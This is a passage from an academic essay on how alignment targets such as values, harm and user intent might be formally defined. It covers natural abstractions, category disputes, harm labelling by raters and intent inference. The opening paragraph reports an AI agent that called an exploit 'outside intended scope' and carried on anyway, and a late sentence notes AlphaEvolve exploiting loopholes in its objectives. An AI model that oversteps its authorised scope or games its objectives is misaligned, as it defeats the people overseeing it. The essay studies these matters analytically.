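These are good reasons to keep revising the target, but they don't show that researchers should do without one. Großmann accepts that AI systems can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. Some intentions are also clear. The paper cites an investigation by the AI evaluation organisation METR into an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. One agent wrote that the exploit was "outside intended scope" and continued anyway, so a better theory of intention would not have helped.

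Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling propose aligning AI with principles produced by a fair process, so that nobody has to find the one correct set of values. Großmann finds this more plausible but says it moves the problem to defining a fair process. That may still be easier, since people who disagree about policy can often agree on how to run an election.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, is more optimistic about formal definitions. AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a podcast interview from 2022, sets out his natural abstraction hypothesis. An abstraction is a summary that keeps the information needed to predict other things and drops the rest. Six numbers are enough to describe the position of a closed water bottle, for instance, even though it contains an enormous number of particles. The hypothesis makes three claims:

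1. Many different kinds of minds in our world would arrive at roughly the same abstractions.
2. These are mostly the abstractions that people already use.
3. They consist mostly of information that still matters far away from its source. Noise wipes out the other details.

Wentworth's favourite evidence is how children learn words. A baby can learn "apple" from one or two examples. If pictures consist of a million black or white dots, there are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible pictures, and a learner with no prior expectations would need about that many examples to tell which ones contain apples. Babies must therefore start with some idea of what kinds of things words can refer to. The argument is convincing for babies, but it is weaker evidence that a very different mind would form the same concepts, because babies all have human brains.

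In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) add that neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people recognise, and that different networks seem to converge on similar ones. But today's large networks learn mostly from text and pictures that people made. If they all learn the category "Hispanic", the reason may be that American institutions have used it for decades. In that case, the shared category would make the networks easier for people to understand, but it would not show that every mind needs it.

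Wentworth also separates the things people value from human values themselves. In the AXRP interview, he says he cares about his trousers, windows and trees, and hardly at all about fluctuations in quantum fields. He thinks the things people care about are generally high-level abstractions, which greatly narrows down what an AI system would have to learn. He is less certain that human values, meaning how people rank these things and trade them off, are a natural abstraction. He also doesn't trust people to report their values accurately. Someone who names kale salad as a favourite food may just be trying to make a good impression. An AI system could therefore have the same concept of a forest as we do and still be wrong about when we would want to cut one down.

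### Formal work as a way to clear up confusion

Researchers in this field sometimes call their aim "deconfusion". Wentworth takes as his model Claude Shannon, who turned the vague idea of information into a quantity measured in bits. On this view, writing a formal definition helps researchers find out what a concept involves, so they can start formalizing it before they fully understand it.

An example in the AXRP interview bears on the complaint about utility maximization. According to certain theorems, a trader must be maximizing some utility function if nobody can extract money from them through a series of trades. Wentworth looked for the utility function of a financial market, which is very hard to exploit, and learned that markets generally don't have one. Suppose the traders in a market together hold 100 shares of Apple and 100 of Google, and later hold 150 of each. They might then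 exchange two Apple shares for one Google share, or one for one, depending on which traders grew richer in between. A single utility function would give the same rate for the same holdings, because the theorems implicitly assumed that history does not matter.

Critics of alignment research say that it takes utility maximization for granted. In this case, a mathematical argument exposed the assumption and showed where it fails. Chouldechova's identity similarly showed that ProPublica and Northpointe were using "fairness" to mean two different conditions that usually conflict.

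Wentworth also thinks that a badly chosen concept can be recognized by its theorems, which need many assumptions and prove little. This test would not have caught the problem with race. Chouldechova's identity is a strong result with few assumptions, but it holds for any two groups, including people born on odd and even dates. A researcher can therefore prove a great deal about the variable A without learning whether it measures race.

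### When two minds can translate each other's concepts

Wentworth and Lorell state part of the hypothesis as a theorem. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. Alice wants to be sure that she can express her variable, Λ, in terms of Bob's, whatever Bob's happens to be. Two conditions matter:

- **Mediation:** once we know Λ, neither observation tells us anything more about the other.
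- **Redundancy:** either observation is enough on its own to work out Λ.

In symbols,

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda) \qquad \text{and} \qquad H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0$$

Here H is the remaining uncertainty in bits, where a fair coin toss has one bit. A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium comes close. We can measure it in any part of the container, and once we know it, the motion of the molecules in one part gives us almost no information about the motion in a distant part.

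The theorem assumes that both agents' variables satisfy mediation. Alice then has her guarantee if and only if her variable, Λ, is also redundant. If Λ can be calculated from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, it is information that they share. Bob's variable accounts for everything they share, so it must contain Λ. The guarantee must also hold if Bob uses X₁ itself as his hidden variable, since X₁ trivially satisfies mediation. Alice must therefore be able to calculate Λ from X₁. The same argument applies to X₂, so Λ must be redundant.

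The result still holds approximately with small errors. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always has the same majority, so it leaves on average only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority. The theorem guarantees that the coin's bias determines the first majority to within about 0.12 bits.

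The guarantee has demanding premises. Alice and Bob must make the same predictions and divide the world into X₁ and X₂ in the same way, and each must have a variable that fully explains the connection between X₁ and X₂. Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. Where one exists, the theorem guarantees that a translation is possible, but Alice and Bob still have to work out which of their words match.

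### Applying the test to race labels

Wentworth and Lorell do not discuss race, so what follows is only an illustration. Suppose a population consists of two groups of equal size, according to people's own descriptions. An interviewer also records each person's group, and disagrees with a share e of each group. Before we see the interviewer's label, we have one bit of uncertainty about how a person describes themselves. Afterwards we have

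$$H = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

If the interviewer disagrees with 2 percent of people, 0.14 bits remain, so the label is close to redundant. An agent with a different theory of how the two records are connected would still have nearly all of the label's information in its model. If the interviewer disagrees with 30 percent, 0.88 bits remain. Guessing would achieve 50 percent agreement, and the interviewer's label, with 70 percent agreement, removes only 0.12 of the original bit.

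BISG, which estimates race from surnames and addresses, depends on the other condition, mediation. It assumes that surname and address are independent within each racial group, which means that race mediates between them. Osoba and colleagues doubted this assumption. Redundancy fails too, since a person named Smith has a 27 percent chance of not identifying as non-Hispanic white.

So race is not a natural latent over surnames and addresses, although it might be one over two forms that the same person filled out a month apart. Whether it is one can also depend on the group. In the mortgage data, BISG's estimates helped identify Black applicants but were almost useless for identifying Native Americans. A researcher who calls a concept natural should therefore say which observations she means.

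### Constructed categories can pass the test

Suppose a state tosses a coin for every newborn and registers the child as Blue or Green. It gives each group its own ten schools and ten housing districts, and assigns the group's members to these at random. We can then tell a person's group from either their school or their district. Once we know the group, knowing the school doesn't help us predict the district. The group is therefore an exact natural latent, although Blues and Greens did not differ until the state began to sort them.

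Real segregation was never this tidy, but it had a similar effect. The more consistently institutions sort people by a category, the more accurately the category predicts where they live, what they earn and how the police treat them. Calling a category "natural" in this sense does not imply that it is biological, and is compatible with both the causal and the constitutive versions of social construction. It also does not settle what would happen if someone's group changed, which causal abstraction is designed to represent.

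People sometimes change the world to change a category. A commenter on an essay by the blogger Zack M. Davis, who is working on a theory of abstraction, gives the example of trees. If we bred many new species that were all unusual in the same way, the most useful summary of "tree" would shift, and people would argue about whether the new species count as trees. The commenter adds that a law can also fix what a word means, but only by relying on other, more natural concepts.

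### May we draw a category for a purpose?

Davis wrote the essay as part of a long dispute about gender categories. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, had argued in *The Categories Were Made For Man, Not Man For The Categories* (2014) that a category can be useful or useless but never false. He imagines telling King Solomon that whales are mammals, not fish. Solomon uses the word *dag* for a finned creature that swims in the sea, and wants to know only whether his coastal or inland ministry should handle whale oil. Alexander thinks that whether whales have tiny hairs is a question of fact, but that there is "no fact of the matter on whether a whale is a fish".

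Alexander compares categories to national borders. Turkey owns a small plot inside Syria because it contains the tomb of an ancestor of the Ottoman Turks. The border is odd but not incorrect, and Turkey accepts it for the sake of the tomb. Similarly, people can decide unclear cases of gender by chromosomes or by self-identification. Alexander had just admitted a transgender man to the hospital who was suicidal because of distress about his body. He argues that no rule of rational thinking forbids drawing the category "man" to include such patients if doing so can save lives.

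Davis replied in 2019 and at greater length in *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* (2021). He thinks the comparison with borders is mistaken, because a category is a model that makes predictions. His example is a factory that sorts objects by blueness (eight levels), egg shape (eight levels) and whether they contain the metal vanadium. A full table of probabilities has 8 × 8 × 2 = 128 entries. But nearly all the objects are either blue eggs, which usually contain vanadium, or red cubes, which do not. With these two categories, the probability of any combination of features is

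$$\sum_{c} P(c)\,P(\text{blueness} \mid c)\,P(\text{shape} \mid c)\,P(\text{vanadium} \mid c)$$

This needs only 31 numbers instead of 127 because the features are independent once we know the category, which is the mediation condition again. If someone moves some red cubes into the category "blue egg", workers will drill for vanadium where there is none. Davis accepts that our values determine what we want to predict, but he says that once we have chosen that, the data determine the best category. Someone who prefers a worse category probably wants other people to make worse predictions, or wants to believe something comforting.

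Readers raised two good objections. One reader argued that an unusual category does not deceive anyone if the speaker openly explains it, since listeners can adjust their predictions. Another imagined a "neural fireplace", a device that makes everyone in a house hallucinate a fire. If buyers don't care about the difference, an architect can sensibly use "fireplace" for all the versions. This reader suggested that "trans women are women" may similarly express a community's values, by conveying that its members make no distinction in most situations.

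Davis answered that people who want to include the neural fireplace should argue that the experience of a fire is what matters, and should not include it just because the manufacturer is a friend who would be sad if they left it out. He also warned against categories that predict nothing beyond their own name, such as the title "Vice President" given to someone whose menial job has not changed.

By this standard, self-identified gender is a useful category for many purposes. It predicts the name and pronouns a person uses and often how strangers treat them. It predicts anatomy less well, but it can still leave little uncertainty. If 1 percent of the patients whom a clinic records as men are trans men, knowing that a patient is a man leaves about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about whether he was born with a prostate. The clinic can remove that uncertainty by asking a separate question. In an audit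 of recruiters, perceived gender would probably predict their decisions better than either chromosomes or self-identification.

Wentworth takes a similar view of whales. In the AXRP interview, he counts them as both fish and mammals, because the fish category is more useful for studying their body shape and the mammal category for studying their genes and metabolism. He says a better sign of a bad concept is that people who use the same word keep confusing each other. "Alignment" may be such a word. Kirk and colleagues, whom Smart and colleagues cite, call it an empty signifier, a term people use without agreeing on what it means.

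### Prediction and authority

The remaining dispute is whether a category can have a purpose other than prediction. Legal adulthood does. People do not change much on their eighteenth birthday, so a psychologist looking for clusters in data on maturity would have no reason to draw a line exactly there. Legislators draw it because courts and shopkeepers need a rule that everyone can apply. The rule then makes the category predictive, since only adults can vote.

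Dong and Wang's distinction between validity and legitimacy applies here. Davis asks whether a category captures what we want to predict, which is a question of validity. Alexander asks which category people should live under, which is closer to a question of legitimacy. A hospital can accept Alexander's reasons when deciding how to address a patient and Davis's when deciding which diseases to screen for.

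The criticisms of alignment research divide in the same way. Smart and colleagues question validity when they complain that most papers either leave values undefined or substitute preferences for them. Formal work can help with this, for instance by showing that a single score cannot represent a population divided over abortion. But their finding that 91 percent of papers don't specify whose values they refer to also raises a question of legitimacy. Even if a reward model predicted its raters' choices perfectly, it would not follow that a few dozen raters should decide how a chatbot talks to people in another country.

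Wentworth and Lorell's theorem also leaves this question open. It could show that an AI system has the same concept of a promise as we do, but not that the system should keep its promises to its developer when they conflict with its promises to a user. A definition can also have authority but be useless for measurement. For example, a parliament could use a fair procedure to adopt a definition of harm that no two inspectors apply in the same way.

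### Stability when society changes

The other real disagreement is about time. A natural latent depends on how the observations are distributed, and in society that distribution can change, for example when a law is repealed. The meaning of a gas's temperature doesn't depend on laws in this way. If the state in the earlier example abolished the separate districts, Blues and Greens would begin to mix. Once 2 percent of each group lived in the other's former district, an address would leave 0.14 bits of uncertainty about a person's group. At 30 percent, it would leave 0.88 bits.

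The formal approach can partly accommodate this. Wentworth and Lorell discuss systems in which one part of the state almost certainly stays the same over a given period while everything else gets scrambled. The stable part is then roughly a natural latent between the beginning and the end of the period. Alignment researchers could similarly ask which values stay the same, and for how long. The wish not to be killed has presumably changed little in centuries, while opinions about how formal a chatbot should be may change in a year. A developer who knew how long each lasts would know which targets to hold fixed and which to keep checking, which would answer much of Großmann's objection that targets move.

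It would not answer the part about AI systems changing the targets. If most people in a country got their advice from one chatbot, and their moral opinions gradually came to match its answers, surveys in any two cities would give nearly the same results year after year. A researcher who tested only for redundancy and stability would conclude that the country's values were an excellent target for alignment, because nothing in the surveys would show that the chatbot had produced them.

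## Harm as a formal variable

Harm looks easier to define formally than values in general because it depends less on opinion. A chatbot that reaches most of a country might change its users' opinions about politeness or abortion, but it could not make an overdose of painkillers safe. Some researchers define harm causally, so that an action harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would have been under some default. Chatbot developers rely more on labels. People or language models compare an answer with a written policy and mark it as harmful or not.

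### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, illustrate their causal definition of harm with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover on their own. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent. Both treatments therefore have a survival rate of 80 percent. According to the paper, doctors still favour treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would have lived without treatment.

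Their model gives patients three independent traits. Half of them are robust, which means they recover untreated, 40 percent are resistant to treatment 1, and 20 percent are allergic to treatment 2. If U is how good an outcome is for the patient (here 1 for survival and 0 for death), the harm of an action a that led to outcome y is

$$h = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar{a}} = y^* \mid a, y)\,\max\{0,\; U(y^*) - U(y)\}$$

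where ā is the default action and y* is an outcome it might have led to. The calculation follows the same three steps as counterfactual fairness. If a patient died after treatment 2, we can infer that he was allergic, but we learn nothing about whether he was robust. We then replace treatment 2 with no treatment and find that he would have had a 50 percent chance of living, so the harm is 0.5. As 20 percent of patients die this way, the expected harm of treatment 2 is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Treatment 1 has an expected harm of zero, because the only patients who die after it would have died anyway.

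Out of 100 patients, treatment 1 saves 30 who would have died, while treatment 2 saves 40 and kills 10 who would have lived. Both save a net 30 lives, so an algorithm that maximizes survival does not distinguish between them. Richens and colleagues therefore subtract the harm, multiplied by a weight λ, from the utility. If λ is 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7. They also applied this method to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to trial data. A dose below the most effective one could reduce the expected harm by 90 percent while reducing the drug's effect by only 2 percent.

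Survival rates alone don't reveal how many patients a treatment harms, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. Suppose a trial finds that 50 of every 100 patients survive without treatment 1 and 80 of every 100 survive with it. The treatment might harm nobody, or it might save all 50 who would have died and kill 20 of the 50 who would have lived. The harm rate of zero for treatment 1 in the example comes from the assumed causal model.

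### Changing the default

Richens and colleagues compared both treatments with no treatment. Their model also gives the expected harm for other defaults:

| Default | Harm of no treatment | Harm of treatment 1 | Harm of treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 |

If treatment 2 is the default, treatment 1 becomes the harmful one, even though each patient's outcome under each treatment is unchanged. Of the 20 patients in 100 who die after treatment 1, 16 are not allergic to treatment 2 and would have survived it.

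Richens and colleagues don't offer a general method for choosing the default. They think the question of whether an action was harmful is ambiguous until someone specifies what to compare it with, and that the context usually implies the comparison. Suppose a doctor and a passing stranger both leave a patient untreated, and the doctor's guidelines require treatment 1. The doctor's default is treatment 1, so her expected harm is 0.30. The stranger has no duty of care, so his default is to do nothing and his expected harm is zero. The medical effects are the same, and the values differ only because of a social norm about what doctors owe their patients.

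Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of utility, d, instead of a default action. Under their definition, an action harms someone if two conditions hold:

1. The person's utility is below d.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Their test for causation can hold other facts fixed, which helps when something else would have done the same damage. In one of their examples, Batman dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball would have killed him. If we hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill him, he would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack harmed him.

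Beckers and his co-authors illustrate the default utility, d, with a customer who doesn't tip a waiter. Suppose the waiter's utility is 1 with a tip and 0.5 without. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, d is 1 and the customer has harmed the waiter. In a European country where nobody expects a tip, d is 0.5 and the customer has done no harm, even though the causal model and the utilities are the same. Beckers and his co-authors consider this flexibility an advantage because people who disagree about whether euthanasia harms a patient in great pain can express their dispute in terms of d.

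A judgment of harm also depends on which alternatives the model includes. Suppose a self-driving car detects a stationary car too late to stop and steers into a safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob. The manufacturer gave the car only two options in such cases, the fence or a worse crash, so it can argue that the harm was justified. Bob thinks that if the car had alerted him, he could have swerved and escaped unhurt. If the model includes this third option, the car harmed him when it had a better alternative. Beckers and colleagues do not try to settle the dispute, but their definition shows that it is about which options belong in the model.

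They also object to default actions. If a doctor follows the guidelines and her patient has a rare and severe allergic reaction, she has clearly harmed him. But if the guidelines set the default, she took the default action and the harm is zero. Richens and colleagues reply that any action has zero harm compared with itself, and that here we should compare the drug with no treatment. They also object that a numerical version of the rival definition counts treatment 1 as harmful because some patients who die after it would have survived treatment 2, which is not how people normally describe the risks of medicines. Each side can get the intuitive answer in its own examples by choosing a suitable default, so these examples don't tell us which default to use when intuitions differ.

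A default based on normal practice can also hide inequality. Tang and colleagues found late breast screening in poor areas, although the guideline was the same in rich and poor areas. The late screening harms nobody if the default is what women there usually get, but it may have harmed many of them if the default is the guideline.

### From a written policy to a training signal

Chatbot developers have no causal model of everything that might follow from an answer, so they write a policy and have raters apply it. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes how the resulting labels are used at every stage of development, as training data, rewards and evaluation scores.

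A typical use is to train a classifier that estimates the probability p that raters would mark an answer as harmful. For each labelled example, training reduces −log(p) if the label is "harmful" and −log(1 − p) if it is not. The developer can then reward a chatbot for each answer with

$$r = \text{helpfulness} - \beta p$$

where β is the weight given to harm. Suppose a nurse asks what dose of a painkiller is dangerous. A full answer has a helpfulness of 0.9 and a p of 0.4, and a refusal has a helpfulness of 0.2 and a p of 0.05. If β is 1, the full answer earns 0.5 and the refusal 0.15, so training favours answering. If β is 3, the full answer earns −0.3 and the refusal 0.05, so training favours refusing. But if raters had seldom marked such answers as harmful and p were only 0.1, the full answer would earn 0.6 even with the higher weight. The raters' reading of the policy can therefore decide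 whether the nurse gets her information.

Benchmark developers usually report the share of answers labelled harmful. Suppose five raters read each of 100 chatbot answers. Nobody objects to 80 of them, two raters object to 12, and all five object to 8. By majority vote, 8 percent of the answers are harmful. The figure is 20 percent if one objection is enough, and 12.8 percent if we average the votes. Oesterling and colleagues write that developers typically use a majority vote, which treats the 12 disputed answers the same as the 80 that nobody objected to.

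Raters may disagree about harm for three reasons. A rater may misunderstand the task, for example by judging the user's question instead of the answer. The policy may be ambiguous, as when it forbids "offensive language" but doesn't mention quoting such language to teach people about it. Or raters may have different values. Better training helps with misunderstandings and clearer wording helps with ambiguity, but someone has to decide whose view counts in a dispute about values. In practice, ambiguity and values are hard to separate, because whoever clarifies a policy has to take a side.

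### What studies of raters have found

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) was an early study of such disagreement. In one part of the dataset, 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations, in which testers had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The researchers removed 19 careless raters, leaving 104. The majority of raters disagreed with an in-house safety expert on 34 percent of the conversations. In nearly all of these, the expert had labelled the conversation unsafe and the majority had not.

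Raters in this study answered 16 questions about each conversation, and a single "yes" was enough to label it unsafe. Some questions were about serious and immediate harm, but others were about whether the chatbot had taken up a controversial topic or promoted a brand. This rule also magnifies mistakes. A rater who wrongly answered "yes" to each question 2 percent of the time, independently, would mark 28 percent of harmless conversations as unsafe.

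Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, recruited a larger pool of 637 people to rate AI-generated images. The raters came in roughly equal numbers from 30 groups, defined by two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. Each of the 1,000 images, shown with the prompt that produced it, was rated by people from 20 to 30 of these groups. Agreement was only 0.24, where 1 would be perfect. The researchers had chosen images that divided earlier raters, so agreement on ordinary images is probably higher.

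The differences between groups were small. When raters scored how harmful they themselves found an image, the probability that a woman gave a higher score than a man was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability that a Black rater gave a higher score than a white rater was 0.57. When raters scored how harmful others would find the image, these probabilities fell to 0.52 and 0.53. But small average differences can change verdicts. In simulations with five raters per image, panels of only Black, only Latinx or only South Asian raters each flagged between 24 and 28 of the 450 images concerning bias that panels of raters from outside that group would have passed. Two automatic classifiers and raters trained in safety policy also missed many of the bias cases that the wider group of raters considered harmful.

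*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) asked 100 Americans to score the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The scale ran from a question about the weather in Seattle to a request for help with trafficking children. Features of the prompts explained about 27 percent of the variation in scores, and the raters' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2 percent. The traits could not have explained much more, since most of the variation was between prompts. Prompts involving child harm, self-harm or crime got higher scores, while those involving psychological or social harm got lower ones. Raters disagreed most about prompts of moderate to high harmfulness. Race did not predict scores on its own, but it slightly changed how much weight raters gave to harm to children.

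If demographic traits explain so little, a panel with the right mix of groups will still leave out most of the disagreement. In a study by Li and colleagues, a language model predicted a rater's scores for other prompts more accurately when it saw 100 of that rater's own scores than when it saw the group's average scores, with an average error of about 20 points instead of 25.

Developers increasingly use language models as raters, but these models can agree with each other without agreeing with people. *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on prompts derived from the DICES conversations. It reports high reliability (0.87) and low sensitivity to demographics (0.12), and concludes that such evaluation can be "demographically robust". Rastogi and colleagues compared a small model's ratings of their images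 with people's ratings. The rank correlation was 0.02, or 0.23 when the prompt specified which group the model should represent. The two studies used different models and materials, so their results don't contradict each other. But if real groups disagree, a rater should arguably be sensitive to demographics.

These studies all sort human raters by race and gender, so they have the same measurement problem as a fairness audit. The DICES researchers put all Asian raters in one group. Rastogi and her co-authors separated South Asian from East Asian raters and found that South Asians flagged several violent and explicit images that others missed, which a single category could hide. Her team used only two genders because they could not recruit enough people for more, and they had no group for Native American or Middle Eastern raters. Both teams treat demographic groups as a proxy for people's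 experiences. Errors in the group labels would tend to shrink the measured gaps between groups, so a gap of 0.57 could understate a real difference.

### Harm and race compared

On a constitutive view of race, being socially classified as a member of a race is part of what makes someone a member. A rater's label is not part of what makes an answer harmful. If an answer recommended a lethal dose and every rater passed it, the dose would still kill people who took it. But a social norm can be part of what makes something a harm, as with the waiter's tip and many insults. A word that is offensive in one country may mean nothing in another.

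This affects how much of Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's criticism of causal models applies to harm. They argued that we can't change a person's race while keeping everything connected with it the same. In the medical example, we can replace one treatment with another without changing what an allergy is, so the causal model is well-defined and only the default is in dispute. For an insult, it is less clear what to hold fixed. If we ask whether a slur would have harmed its target in a society without racism, we change what the slur means, and perhaps what the target's race means too.

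People have some authority over both demographic labels and harm labels. Dong and Wang objected to gender predictions because the person classified can't contest them. A person likewise knows better than a rater whether an image upsets her, though she may not know whether a drug has damaged her liver. But harm labels usually come from a third party who has to imagine the people affected. *Just a strange pic* (2025), another study of image raters, found that the gap between ratings of "harmful to me" and "harmful to others" varied between demographic groups. It was unclear whether raters had different people in mind or made different assumptions about how sensitive the same people were. A user whose question is refused is in a worse position than a defendant whose race is recorded incorrectly on a form, because she never sees the label and has no record to correct.

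Race and harm both have clear cases. In Michigan, investigators and school records agreed about the race of roughly nine children in ten, though people who agree on who is Black may still disagree completely about what race is. With harm, people can also agree on the reasons, and hardly anyone thinks that trafficking children might be harmless. In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) report that some moral traditions assume a shared minimum that includes avoiding harm, though groups interpret it differently. The research literature makes little use of this common ground. Dönmez and Falenska reviewed 281 papers on alignment in language technology, and the most common label for a paper's goal for its system was "underspecified". Smart and colleagues found a similar vagueness about values.

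Classification changes behaviour in both cases, but for harm labels this is partly intended. A developer trains the chatbot until fewer of its answers get the label, so the label shapes the answers it is later used to measure. If raters tend to mark frank medical warnings as harmful, the chatbot will give fewer of them and its benchmark score will improve, even if patients end up worse informed. People's judgments may shift too, as in Hacking's looping effects. In the *PluriHarms* study, people with more experience of online abuse gave higher harm scores. The experience might have changed what they considered harmful, or sensitive people might be more likely to notice and remember abuse.

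Harm differs from race most clearly in cases of death and injury, which happen whether or not anyone classifies them. A developer can therefore try to prevent mass poisoning without first settling what harm is, and criticism of using race as a variable gives her no reason to stop.

A constructionist can reply that most disputed labels concern other things, such as stereotypes, insults and political bias, and that whether these count as harms depends largely on how people classify them. Even in the example of the two treatments, where the only bad outcome was death and nobody disagreed about who had died, changing the default changed which treatment counted as harmful. Whether a doctor harmed a patient can therefore depend on social norms, even though whether the patient died does not. The developer can still count deaths without choosing a default. She needs one only if she also wants to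 distinguish patients whom the treatment killed from patients whom it failed to save.

### Choosing a concept for its purpose

If no single default is correct, we can ask which one would be most useful. Philosophers call this conceptual engineering, the project of assessing and improving the concepts we use. In an early example, Haslanger designed a definition of "woman" to help study and end subordination. *What Is AI Safety? What Do We Want It to Be?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) applies the method to the field of AI safety. It argues that a good concept of the field should explain what its central research projects have in common and help reduce the harm that AI systems cause. It concludes that AI safety should cover all research aimed at preventing or reducing such harm. Work on bias and privacy would then belong to the field as much as work on catastrophes, and politicians who consult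 AI safety experts should hear from researchers in both areas.

This definition takes the concept of harm as given. If harm meant only death and injury, much of the research on bias would again fall outside the definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge in a footnote that AI safety work generally assumes that the outcome in question is harmful and that we can measure whether it has occurred. Anyone who accepts their conclusion therefore has to ask the same question about harm.

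They also borrow Haslanger's distinction between a manifest concept, which people believe they are applying, and an operative concept, which determines how they classify things. A written safety policy corresponds to the manifest concept of harm, and the raters' labels reveal the operative one. Oesterling and colleagues offer a way to compare the two. They record which of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, each text contains, and then find the simple rules that best reproduce a given rater's labels. When the raters were language models, these rules predicted more than 80 percent of the labels. If some raters' rules treat any mention of a weapon as unsafe but the policy forbids only instructions for using one, the developer can correct either the raters or the policy.

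Different purposes call for different concepts of harm. A drug regulator assessing the risks of a medicine should compare it with a placebo, while a court deciding whether a doctor was negligent should compare her decision with standard care. A chatbot developer would do better to label physical danger, insults and brand promotion separately than to merge them into "unsafe", because a mistake about a lethal dose matters more than a mistake about an advertisement. She could also keep the full spread of ratings for insults, where raters' values differ, and follow expert judgment on doses.

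But people can have bad purposes, or conflicting ones. A company that chooses its own default may be tempted to pick one that misleads others, which was Davis's worry about unnatural categories. The carmaker could give its cars only two options to avoid the charge that it had a better alternative. Bob, who paid for the car and was in it when it hit the fence, would want the definition to include the option of waking him up.

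## User intent as a formal variable

Formal models estimate user intent, much as audits of car loans estimate race. The standard model assumes that each user has a fixed goal, hidden from the system, and that the user's words and actions are evidence of it. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system observes a person's behaviour and infers the reward function, a numerical score for outcomes, that best explains it. In an assistance game, the system also has to maximise this function without knowing it, which gives the system a reason to watch the person and ask questions.

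People don't always choose what is best for them, so these methods usually allow for some noise. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the most common formula, in which the probability of a choice c rises with its expected utility:

$$P(c) \propto e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)]}$$

If β is 0, the person chooses at random. If two options have utilities of 2 and 1, the person picks the better one 73 percent of the time when β is 1 and 95 percent when β is 3. With two options and a β of 1, the choice rule is the Bradley–Terry formula that developers use to train reward models.

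### "Delete the old files"

Suppose a user tells an AI agent to "delete the old files". She might mean files that nobody has opened for a year, or earlier drafts of a report she has now finished. The system considers both equally likely at first. It estimates that 60 percent of users with the first goal would word the request this way, but only 20 percent of users with the second, since most of those would say "drafts". By Bayes' rule, the probability of the first goal is

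$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.75$$

and the probability of the second is 0.25.

Actions count as evidence too. If the user has just opened the folder of drafts, which 10 percent of users with the first goal and 60 percent with the second would do, the probabilities change to 0.33 and 0.67. This assumes that words and actions are independent once we know the goal. (If either one alone were enough to reveal the goal, it would be a natural latent.)

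The system can use the same model to decide when to ask the user a question. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a question as the best result the system can expect after the answer, minus the best it can expect now. Suppose that deleting the right files is worth 1 and deleting the wrong ones is worth −9. Given only the user's words, the likelier goal has a probability of 0.75, so acting on it has an expected value of 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 9 = −1.5. Doing nothing is better, at 0. Asking first is worth 1, so the question has a value of 1. If a wrong deletion were worth 0 instead of −9, acting without asking would be worth 0.75, and the question would be worth only 0.25.

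### A user who has not decided

Suppose the user saw a warning that her disk was full and typed the request without any particular files in mind. The system still calculates 0.75 and 0.25, because the probabilities of its listed goals must add up to 1. Adding "undecided" to the list would let the system represent her situation, but there would still be no goal to infer. The likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.2 are probabilities of the words given the goal, so they make sense only if she had the goal before she typed the words. If she decides when the system asks her, the question helped produce her answer, but the system treats that answer as a goal she already had.

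*How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) reviews 198 papers on interactive AI systems and distinguishes three reasons why a request may lack a detail. The user may not care about the detail, such as the order in which the system deletes the files. She may have an answer in mind that she hasn't given. Or she may not have an answer yet, but would accept some options and reject others if she saw them. The standard model fits the second case. If she doesn't care, a question wastes her time, and if she hasn't decided, a list of the files would probably help her more than a question.

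Some tests of AI systems assume that the user has already decided what they want. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which a program picks one goal at random from a list, and a simulated user answers the assistant's questions according to that goal. The assistant scores 1 for identifying exactly that goal and 0 otherwise, with points deducted for the length of its messages and for unhelpful exchanges, including those in which the user gives an uncertain reply. Penalizing uncertain replies is reasonable when the question is which of two people with the same name the user means. But 377 of the requests are about choosing a product, and an assistant helping a real shopper decide would probably hear "I'm not sure" quite often.

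Experts can also be undecided. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes people using AlphaEvolve, an AI system for mathematical discovery. They typically could not fully describe their objective at the start and used experiments to define it. They also had to learn how the system tended to exploit loopholes in the objectives they gave it.

### Preferences that depend on the question

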